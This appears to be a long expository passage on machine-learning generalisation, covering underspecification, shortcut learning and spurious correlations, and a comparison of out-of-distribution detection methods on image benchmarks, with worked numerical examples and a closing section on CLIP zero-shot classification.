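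The key assumption is that the change is unrelated to the features the classifier uses. If Δ points against θ, the last term can be large, and two classifiers with equal original accuracy can differ widely in accuracy on the new inputs. For example, a cat classifier that relies on sofas would do much worse on outdoor photos, while one that relies on ears might not.

The experiments had exceptions too. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. The worst case was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that classifiers label as containing a tumour or not. Classifiers with 95% accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Altering the training images more heavily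 reduced this spread but did not remove it.

### One hundred copies with the same score

The classifiers in that comparison differed in design, but McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that even copies of one model can behave very differently. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained network and used the same training data, differing only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples.

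On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and a typical pair gave the same answer to 93% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences that require attention to word order, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

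Many copies had evidently learned a shortcut, answering "implied" whenever all the words of one sentence also appear in the other. This usually works on the standard test, so a copy's score there gives little indication of whether it uses the shortcut. All the copies failed on some kinds of sentences. For example, none got more than 4% right on passive sentences such as "the senators were helped by the managers", which doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers.

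BERT is small and old by current standards, and newer models handle such sentences easily. The experiment still shows that training can leave the choice between rules to chance. The standard score of about 84% also leaves some room for differences, but McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by other researchers where the scores left almost none. Fifty copies of a network that replaced symbols in a sequence all scored above 99% on their standard test. On the set of changed inputs where they varied most, they scored from close to 0% to over 90%.

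The usual name for this problem, underspecification, comes from D'Amour and colleagues (2022), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many distinct models that perform equally well on test data. D'Amour and colleagues stress-tested models from the same procedure, using inputs chosen to bring out differences between them. ADLM, a laboratory-medicine association, reports that they examined 50 such models. They found underspecification in classifiers of retina and skin photographs, and in models for language, genomics and predicting patients' risks.

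Rules A and B, which agree on every pet but disagree on every pizza, therefore have counterparts among real trained networks. McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the fact that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on small chance differences in training.

### When the background predicts the label

Training can favour the wrong rule systematically, not only by chance. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn that any animal on grass is a cow. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation.

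Suppose that 95% of the dogs in a training distribution are on grass and 95% of the cats are indoors. A classifier that ignores the animal and answers "dog" for grass and "cat" for indoors is 95% accurate. If it is then used at a shelter that photographs all its dogs indoors and all its cats on grass, its accuracy falls to 0%.

Real networks usually combine the shortcut with features of the animal, so they fail less completely. Waterbirds, a standard test, has water and land birds on water and land backgrounds, and the background usually matches the bird. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that an ordinarily trained network was 57.3% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, where guessing would give 50%. This has little effect on the average because mismatched combinations are rare. If 95% of the photographs were typical, a network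 that scored 99% on those and 57.3% on mismatched ones would still score 96.9% overall.

A trained network usually gets both kinds of training photograph right, so its loss can't be used to tell them apart. Kumar instead found the reversed photographs by altering the inputs slightly, which changed the network's answers far more often on those photographs. Kumar's explanation is that the network uses one shared rule for the typical photographs and fits each of the others separately, and that these separate fits are fragile. Giving the photographs found in this way more weight in training raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when correct background labels were used.

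Part of the weakness can therefore be fixed, even when nobody has labelled the backgrounds. But the method needs some reversed photographs in the training data, and it would find none if every dog were on grass.

### When higher accuracy goes with worse results

A classifier that becomes more accurate on its task by relying more on a shortcut can become less accurate on other data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested for this on the Camelyon17 tumour images. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and produced 1,000 classifiers by repeatedly retraining the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. They trained another 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes them to rely on different features.

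Within most of the ten groups, classifiers that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate at the new one. Among the more varied classifiers, the two accuracies rose together up to a point, then accuracy at the new hospital fell. This resembles the rise and fall that Krumpl and colleagues found for detecting unknown classes, although the tasks differ.

Teney and colleagues explain why earlier comparisons missed the pattern. When they put all ten groups on one chart and kept only the classifiers with ten passes of training, the points spread out vertically and the downward trends were no longer visible. Researchers who keep only the version of each network with the best task accuracy also discard the versions that would have revealed a trade-off. The team tested five other collections and found inverse correlations, to varying extents, in four. Their experiments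 show that such reversals occur in real data, but they say it is hard to estimate how often.

They also prove, for a simple linear model, that adding a shortcut feature lowers the error on the training distribution but raises it on a new distribution where the feature's relation to the label has changed enough. Larger changes break more of these relations. They therefore expect accuracy to carry over when the change is mild. Under larger changes, they expect accuracy on the original distribution to predict accuracy on the new one poorly, or the more accurate classifiers to do worse there. Under extreme changes, they expect every classifier to have low accuracy on the new distribution.

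Wrong labels in the training data can have the same effect. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where the colour partly predicted the label, and changed some of the labels at random. Accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on digits with a weaker colour link were positively correlated when few labels were wrong, but negatively correlated when many were. They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images, where the region partly predicted the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The correlation was negative only for networks that had memorized the wrong labels. It was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the network had memorized the wrong ones.

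To memorize a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail that sets that example apart. Sanyal and colleagues analyse what this costs in a linear classifier. Suppose it gives k irrelevant features weights of equal size w, and no input it labels positive has a score above C. In a new setting, each irrelevant feature shifts by a random amount with spread σ, and on average the shift goes against the classifier by γ. If kwγ is at least C, the chance that a positive input now gets the wrong label is at least

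1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(γ − C/(kw))² / (2σ²)

With w = 0.1, C = 2, γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, this guarantees an error rate of at least 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 98.9% for 100. More training data can increase the error because it adds more wrong labels to memorize. In the linear experiments with noisy labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on the training distribution and lowered it on the new one.

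A corruption probability of 0.5 is far above what a careful collection of pet photographs would have, so the satellite result is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how often it matters. Engineers can also avoid much of the effect by stopping training early.

### What benchmarks and averages leave out

The regular lines that Miller and colleagues found may be partly due to the choice of test. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks for changed inputs contain no change that would make a shortcut harmful. If the cows in the new photographs also stand on grass, a classifier that relies on grass stays accurate, but the test provides no evidence about how it would classify a cow on a beach. Salaudeen had earlier worked out, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as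 Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a test is useful only if the link between shortcut and label reverses or becomes much weaker. Benchmarks that meet this condition don't show a strong positive line.

This criticism is weaker if the classifier's users also photograph cows on grass. A benchmark that preserves the shortcut is then a fair test of ordinary use and is misleading only for unusual cases.

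Those unusual cases may be numerous. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined benchmarks where accuracy carries over on average. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each benchmark and recorded which images each model got right. They then used an optimization procedure to search for a set of images on which the models with higher task accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest such set for several benchmarks, counting only sets where the correlation between task accuracy and accuracy on the set was −0.3 or lower.

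| Task | Inputs from the new setting | Largest set with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments: toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images from one new hospital: tumour or not | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of seven kinds of object | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

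For the chest X-rays, the correlation between task accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the selected 55,000. The overall correlation was positive because accuracy on the remaining 23% rose steeply as task accuracy increased. It must have risen more than three times as fast as accuracy on the selected images fell to make the overall trend upward.

A search through tens of thousands of images might find an unfavourable pattern by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used one group of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The result held even when the two groups had different designs. Randomly chosen images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just difficult or badly labelled.

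It is harder to say what the selected images have in common. Among the X-rays, one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) was somewhat more common than usual, at 68% compared with 61%. Nobody has described what the selected tissue slides share. A negative correlation means that the more accurate models tend to do worse on these images than the less accurate ones, though they may still do well. But a hospital that chose its model by overall accuracy could choose the worse one for most of its patients.

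For models that learn from both images and text and were not trained on these tasks, the correlations on the same selected images were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that such models avoid shortcuts. The models may have been trained on the public test images, or both settings may have been equally unfamiliar to them.

### Equal performance and AI safety

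Some AI safety researchers take underspecification as a warning about far more capable systems. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that two networks can perform equally well in training while computing their answers differently. Such networks may behave differently on new inputs. Most current methods of AI alignment, which aims to make a system try to do what people want, change the training data and so influence what the network learns only indirectly. A good score doesn't show whether the network learned the intended rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing can't assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems, and that researchers need to understand how data shapes a network's internal structure.

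McCoy's copies of BERT provide some support for the link between structure and behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by other researchers, who found that copies that used grammar and copies that used the word-overlap shortcut occupied separate "basins". A basin is a region of weights with low loss, separated from other such regions by weights with higher loss. The difference in behaviour thus matched a difference in the networks that did not show up in the standard score.

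Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect simple but wrong rules. In Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data, the log of the odds in favour of a simple solution over a complex one is approximately

(λ_complex − λ_simple) × log n − n × (loss_simple − loss_complex)

Here n is the number of training examples and λ measures a solution's effective complexity. Suppose the simple rule's average loss is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 10. With 1,000 examples the result is about +59, which overwhelmingly favours the simple rule. With 20,000 it is about −101, which favours the complex rule. If the two rules fit the training distribution equally well, the last term is zero, and more data of the same kind strengthens the preference for the simple rule. This would happen with a background shortcut that worked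 on every training photograph. The formula is an approximation for large n, and networks learn by gradient descent, which need not find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours.

Developers don't have to rely on one standard test. McCoy and colleagues needed only a set of simple sentences to distinguish copies of a model that the standard test could not. Datanami (2020) reports that D'Amour and colleagues recommend building stress tests for each application, such as testing a model that predicts patients' risks on data from later years, other hospitals and different groups of patients. Each test eliminates some of the rules that a model with a good standard score could be following.

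Variety in the training data helps only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails, as *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) shows, again with coloured digits. The colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one group, 80% in a second and only 10% in a third. Standard methods did well on the first two groups and badly on the third. Adding a training group with a 70% match left a wide gap between the worst and the typical accuracy, while adding one with a 20% match made the gap much smaller.

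Someone therefore has to guess which shortcuts a model might use. D'Amour and colleagues call good coverage of possible failures "a major challenge", in a passage quoted by Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning*. Even a known shortcut is hard to test for when examples that break it are scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores overestimated how well corrected models would do on the final test. For one collection of face photographs, relying on those scores meant choosing a worse model. If the validation data has only two examples from a rare group, a model can get both right by luck.

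Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that their own alternative may be intractable. The tools for it are also still unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, where they would matter most. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding meaningful features inside a network, can help uncover simple shortcuts but often fail on out-of-distribution data. For now, varied tests are the more dependable way to find out which rule a model has learned, though they can't provide the assurance that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want.

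## Trials of ways to let a classifier answer "neither"

Researchers have tried many ways to let a dog-or-cat classifier answer "neither". Some methods compute a new score from the trained network's logits or features without changing the network. Others change the training or add a second model. Any of these methods is worth using only if it detects unfamiliar inputs better than a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence.

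Much of the evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose car-and-truck network labelled dogs "truck". They tested most of the popular remedies and concluded that none solves the problem. Later papers support some of their findings and contradict others.

### Scores from the logits

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so the simplest repair is a score that keeps it. One such score is the largest logit itself. Another is the energy, which uses all the logits:

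E(x) = −T × log Σ e^(z_k / T)

Here z_k is the logit for class k, the sum is over all classes, and T is a constant. When T is 1, the energy is the score from Liu and colleagues' house-number example with its sign reversed, so familiar inputs should have low energy. A threshold of −8 on the energy, or 8 on the largest logit, would accept the invented cat from the first section and reject the invented pizza, although the classifier gave both the same confidence.

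On real images, using the largest logit instead of confidence helps in some cases but not others. Li and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. It lowered the share of texture photographs accepted at the 95% setting from 66% to 54%. But on ImageNet-OOD, whose images differ from the familiar ones mainly in their classes, the share rose from 77% to 80%. A pizza with strong cat features will have both a high cat logit and high confidence, so the classifier will accept it under either score.

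### Distance in feature space

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance, squared, is

D²(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

where f is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Suppose there are just two unrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A pizza that differs from the average cat by 2 in the first feature gets a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second feature, it gets 2²/0.25 = 16. The detector therefore reacts strongly to differences that are rare among familiar images and can miss a pizza that differs only in a feature that already varies a lot among pets.

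Nearest-neighbour detectors instead use an input's distance to the closest training images. This requires no assumption about the shape of each class, but for ImageNet the detector must store and search the features of 1.28 million photographs.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, compared 15 existing detectors on four ImageNet classifiers: two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table gives the AUROC of some of the detectors, averaged over near and far unknown classes.

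| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Largest logit | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Energy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SCALE (rescales the features first) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GEN (a form of entropy) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ViM (features and logits together) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

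SCALE was the best detector for ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 it did far worse than plain confidence. Energy also helped on both convolutional networks and hurt on both transformers. An engineer who replaces the network may therefore have to choose the detector again. Earlier results showed that changing the training recipe can have the same effect.

Combining scores might help if they fail on different images. TriScore combines a version of energy with measures of how close the network is to switching labels and how much its output changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Its average AUROC on ordinary unknown classes was 0.827, behind seven of the 15 existing detectors. Its advantage was on familiar photographs altered to make the network misclassify them. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and confidence scores together, which helped some models with textures but gave no clear advantage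 on ImageNet-OOD or nature photographs. ViM did not consistently beat the separate scores either.

### A separate yes-or-no output for each class

The softmax probabilities have to sum to 1, but a network can give each class its own probability instead:

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−c)

P(dog) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

If both logits are −3, both probabilities are 4.7%, and the program can answer "neither". The formula now allows that answer, but the training photographs still show only cats and dogs, so the cat output learns to be low for dogs without any example that trains it to be low for a pizza. The invented pizza's logits of 3.2 and 0.4 would give 96% for "cat" and 60% for "dog".

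With two classes, the separate outputs may not differ from softmax at all. Every training photograph that is a "yes" for one output is a "no" for the other. If the last layer's weights and constants start at zero, the dog logit is always the negative of the cat logit, as it is with softmax. The two probabilities then add up to 1 for every input, including pizzas. Different starting weights can break this symmetry, but nothing in the training data teaches the network to give both classes a low probability when the input is neither.

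The design is more promising with many classes. In a classifier with a thousand classes, the cat output is trained on 999 other kinds of object as examples of "no", and some of what it learns from them may apply to pizzas.

### Training on sample outliers

In outlier exposure, engineers collect images that belong to none of the classes and train the network to be unsure about them. The loss becomes

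L = (average loss on familiar images) + α × (average loss on outliers, with equal targets for every class)

For a dog-or-cat classifier, the target for each outlier is 50% "dog" and 50% "cat", and α sets how much the outliers count. The finished classifier still has only two labels, so the program has to reject inputs for which the classifier's confidence is low.

Li and colleagues trained a small network on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with and without photographs of other objects as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of unknown classes in most of the test collections, but not in the collection of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also lowered accuracy on the familiar classes. On changed inputs, such as foggy photographs and images of the same objects from other collections, it cut accuracy by more than 10%. A network that has learned to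 be unsure about a wide range of images may also be unsure about altered images of the classes it knows.

Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) found in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* that outliers that closely resemble the known classes can do more damage. They measured how many familiar images each system both accepted and labelled correctly as the number of accepted unknowns varied. In small tests with four known classes, methods that trained on outliers beat those that didn't by up to 5.9 percentage points. In their hardest ImageNet test, where the outliers were similar to the known classes, outlier exposure mostly did worse than ordinary training.

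Their explanation is that a network can produce equal probabilities by shrinking an image's features towards zero, which also shrinks the features of any known class that the outliers resemble. To check this, they trained networks on handwritten digits, using outliers that resembled a 1 or a 9. With outlier exposure and a related method, the networks accepted and correctly labelled only 58% to 89% of the 1s, depending on the detector, compared with over 96.7% of the digits that the outliers didn't resemble.

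### An added "anything else" class

Engineers can instead give the outliers their own label. A classifier for "dog", "cat" and "anything else" uses the usual softmax and loss, and it answers "anything else" when that class has the highest probability. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to correct the mismatch between what a classifier learns and what a detector needs, provided the outlier examples represent what the system will encounter.

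They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" class, and then tested it on the other classes in the same collection. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but couldn't reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The training used only two kinds of outlier, so the test is better evidence of how the method fails than of how often it does.

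With more outliers, the added class did much better. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that it consistently outperformed the other training methods on both small and large tests and avoided the damage to similar-looking known classes. The network has to give "anything else" a high probability for each outlier, which it can't do with features close to zero. Combining the added class with a detector that uses the size of the features gave the largest improvement, 8.3 percentage points on the hardest ImageNet test.

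The two results conflict less than they seem to. In van den Bergh and colleagues' harder tests, the training outliers and the unknown test classes came from related parts of ImageNet's category tree, which is close to the condition Li and colleagues set.

An earlier study found a geometric reason to prefer the added class. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on two clusters of points in a plane, with outliers in a ring around each cluster. The network trained to be unsure about the outliers was still highly confident about many points further out, while the network with an added class rejected them. This fits the theorem of Hein and colleagues. A ReLU network stays unsure far from the data only if its highest logits grow at the same rate, which training doesn't enforce. An added class avoids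 this requirement because its own logit can grow fastest.

Vernekar and colleagues couldn't prove that this will always happen. When they scattered the outliers over the whole test area instead, both methods worked. In a plane, a few thousand points can cover the area or surround a cluster, but images have far too many dimensions for that. The team also used a second network to generate the outliers, but even in two dimensions its points didn't surround the clusters.

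The number of outliers engineers can collect depends on the application. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines by sound, where recordings of healthy machines are fairly easy to get. It argues that examples that fully represent what a system will encounter are hard to find, so a detector should be able to use however many are available.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

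An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. If they disagree about an image, the disagreement may be a sign that the training data didn't settle the answer. Bayesian methods apply the same idea to a whole probability distribution over possible networks. They divide the uncertainty in the averaged prediction into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

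H is the entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits when one class has 100% probability to 1 bit when each has 50%. Suppose two networks each give a blurred animal 50% "cat". Their average and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. Now suppose one network gives a pizza 99% "cat" and the other gives it 99% "dog". The average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is 0.92 bits. Measuring disagreement can therefore separate ambiguous pets from some unknown classes, which the plain confidence rule can't do. But if both networks give the pizza 94% "cat", the disagreement is zero and the ensemble accepts it.

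Li and colleagues argue that disagreement among plausible networks is the wrong measure of unfamiliarity. As the training set grows, fewer networks remain plausible and they disagree less, although pizzas are just as unfamiliar as before. When they applied a Bayesian method to the last layer of a three-class network, more training data made the method worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary network.

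The experiment is less general than the argument. The last layer is a simple linear model whose weights enough data will fix almost completely, but a whole network is far more flexible. Rules A and B, which agree on every pet and disagree on every pizza, would both fit an unlimited number of pet photographs, and an ensemble containing both would flag every pizza. But engineers can't be sure of getting such a pair, because networks with the same design and data may well make the same mistake.

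### Models of the input density

The methods so far start from a classifier. Another approach trains a model of the familiar images, without labels, and rejects any input that the model gives a low probability density. This seems to address the problem directly, since a pizza should be very improbable among photographs of pets.

Li and colleagues object that a low density is not the same as a high chance of being unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x comes from the unfamiliar source are proportional to

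p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a density model supplies only the bottom of this fraction. They give a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC works out at 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its centre moved far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and scores 0.921, the best possible.

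The same thing happened with real features. The Mahalanobis detector is in effect a density model with one bell-shaped cloud per class. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced its measured covariances with equal variances for every feature, it described familiar images less well but got steadily better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD. In the two-feature example above, equal variances of 1 would give both pizzas a squared distance of 4, so the detector would no longer discount a difference in the more variable feature.

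Density also depends on details that may not matter to the user. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is will assign a typical dog photograph about a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat photograph, although both are familiar. Generative image models have a related weakness. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting nature photographs as unfamiliar but failed badly on close-up textures. It could often reconstruct noisy versions of the textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

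Some researchers look for typical inputs instead of probable ones. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 150,528 dimensions, the number of values in a small colour photograph, nearly every sample lies about 388 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but no sample comes near it. Whether a test rejects an atypical input depends on which property it measures. A test based on distance from the centre would reject an input of all zeros, but one based on the average of the values would accept it, because real samples also have an average close to zero.

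Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, agree that density alone fails but defend the full ratio as a principled method. In the one-dimensional example, the logarithm of the ratio is 2x − 2, which ranks inputs from left to right and reaches the best possible AUROC of 0.921. But computing the ratio requires a model of the unfamiliar inputs, which they call a proxy. Choosing this model raises the same problem as choosing outliers for training.

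### Larger models and harder tests

Larger networks with more varied training data learn more features, including some that separate unknown classes from known ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, the confidence rule accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest model they tested. A rule based on the largest logit accepted 80% and 45%. This is an improvement, but several of the best models in a wider comparison had trained on the larger version of ImageNet, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

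Even the largest model had an estimated irreducible error of over 5% on this test, based on a linear oracle, and practical detectors performed much worse than the oracle.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (September 2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues made an even harder test. They started with 2,597 images from ImageNet's validation set that other researchers had been unable to assign to any of its thousand classes, and kept 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Because these images came from the same source as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely on differences between collections to tell them apart.

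They tested eight classifiers, each with 21 detectors. With the best detector for each classifier, FPR@95 ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%, so most unknown images still got a label. Versions of the Mahalanobis distance were best for six of the eight. Even when they included models that match images to text, no combination of model and detector had an FPR@95 below 51%.

These images are an extreme case, because people had already mistaken them for the known classes. One of the strongest classifiers had an FPR@95 3.8 times lower on the hand-checked NINCO images than on these, which works out to roughly 17% to 21%. A current detector may therefore miss between a fifth and two-thirds of unknown inputs, depending on what they are.

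### Medical images

A hospital can't rely on detector rankings from photographs of everyday objects. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical classifiers: one for cells in tissue images, one for instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one that separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The near OOD images included other cancer types, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

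| Detector | Average AUROC, near OOD |
|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.49 |
| Energy | 0.49 |
| Confidence | 0.53 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (averages runs with parts of the network switched off) | 0.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer of features | 0.79 |
| ViM | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.96 |

Scores from the logits were close to guessing, and so was dropout, an approximation to a Bayesian method that takes little compute. Detectors that use features did much better. The supplement to *OpenMIBOOD* shows that they also did better than logit-based detectors in all three settings, with the widest gap on brain scans, where feature-based detectors averaged 0.92 and logit-based ones 0.52. On ImageNet, the logit-based methods generally did better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, so their features form tighter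 clusters, but they leave the exact reasons open.

The surgical classifier's logits can mislead. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled a familiar image "grasper", but 94% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments from another kind of operation. Logit-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.34 on those images, so they usually ranked the unfamiliar instruments as more familiar than the training classes.

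The 0.96 in the last row is misleading too. That detector uses early layers of the network, which respond to basic properties such as edges and colours. It separated tumour cells almost perfectly when they came from a different scanner, institution and species, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and institution. It was therefore mostly detecting changes in appearance. It also used examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images to weight the layers, and a hospital would have no examples of a disease nobody had anticipated.

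### Whether the detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think these failures have a common cause. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but the detectors measure something else. Logit-based detectors measure how uncertain a network is about which known label to choose, and feature-based detectors measure how unusual an input's features are. Li and colleagues therefore call the use of ordinary classifiers to detect such inputs "fundamentally flawed" and expect no adjustment to fix it.

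Arguably, a detector can measure unfamiliarity poorly and still be useful, as long as it works on the inputs a particular system will meet. One that works well on food and furniture may be good enough for a photo album, even if it fails on wolves. Bayes' rule also counts against a stricter standard, because computing the chance that an input is unfamiliar requires some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs are like. The theorems on learnability count against it too.

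Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps, and that an "anything else" class can work if its examples are representative. But they doubt that engineers can often find such examples. They give the example of self-driving cars, which encounter something different each time.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds directly to the thesis and finds the same gap between detectors and an oracle. Across 19 tests on seven datasets, an oracle given labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. The gap varied a lot between tests. For memos among scanned documents, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.937 and the oracle 0.985. For posts about Mac hardware among newsgroup topics, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the oracle scored 0.88.

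Balachandran also shows that a detector can score badly because the test is flawed. One detector first scored 0.326 on the memos, much worse than guessing. The network had trained on memos, so they were familiar, and the detector was right to accept them. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

The thesis is therefore right that these methods can't give a general assurance, since good results on one unknown class are little evidence of good results on another. But it doesn't show that the methods are useless for a system whose operators know roughly which unfamiliar inputs to expect and have tested for them.

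### What a detector does to 1,000 inputs

Suppose a deployed classifier receives 1,000 inputs, 50 of them from unknown classes, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%. At the 95% threshold, the detector rejects 5% of the 950 familiar inputs, or about 47. It accepts 60% of the 50 unknown inputs, so 30 still receive a label, and it rejects the other 20.

About 70% of the 67 or so inputs that the detector rejects are ordinary dogs and cats. If a person checks the rejected images, catching 20 errors may justify the extra work. If the program gives no answer for those images, the detector is worth using only if a wrong label is at least 2.4 times as bad as a needless rejection, ignoring any familiar images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway. The trade-off is worse when unknown inputs are rarer. If only 5 in 1,000 inputs were unknown, the detector would catch 2 of them and reject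 about 50 familiar inputs.

A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. Gursoy and Mansard use the reverse version of FPR@95, which measures the share of familiar images rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For GEN on ViT-B/16, that share was 51.5%.

| Threshold | Familiar inputs rejected (of 950) | Unknown inputs labelled (of 50) |
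|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts 95% of familiar inputs, with an FPR@95 of 60% | About 47 | 30 |
| Catches 95% of unknown inputs, at the rate for GEN on ViT-B/16 | About 489 | 2 or 3 |

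## Whether general-purpose AI models say that no option fits

A dog-or-cat network can only use features it learned from pets to classify a picture of a pizza. A general-purpose model's training data usually includes many pizzas, and the model can name one when a user asks what a picture shows. The question is whether it will reject both options when the user asks only "dog or cat?"

### Choosing from a supplied list of labels

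CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is an image-text model that can sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained to separate. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image's list is more similar to its own caption's list than to those of other captions.

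To make a classifier from CLIP, an engineer writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes how similar the image is to each text, multiplies the similarities by a constant of about 100, and applies softmax. Suppose a photo of a pizza has a similarity of 0.21 to the cat text and 0.19 to the dog text. The logits are 21 and 19, so the result is 88% "cat". CLIP can recognise pizzas, but the two-label list still forces a choice between cat and dog. If the engineer adds "a photo of a pizza" and its similarity is 0.30, the result is 99.99% "pizza".

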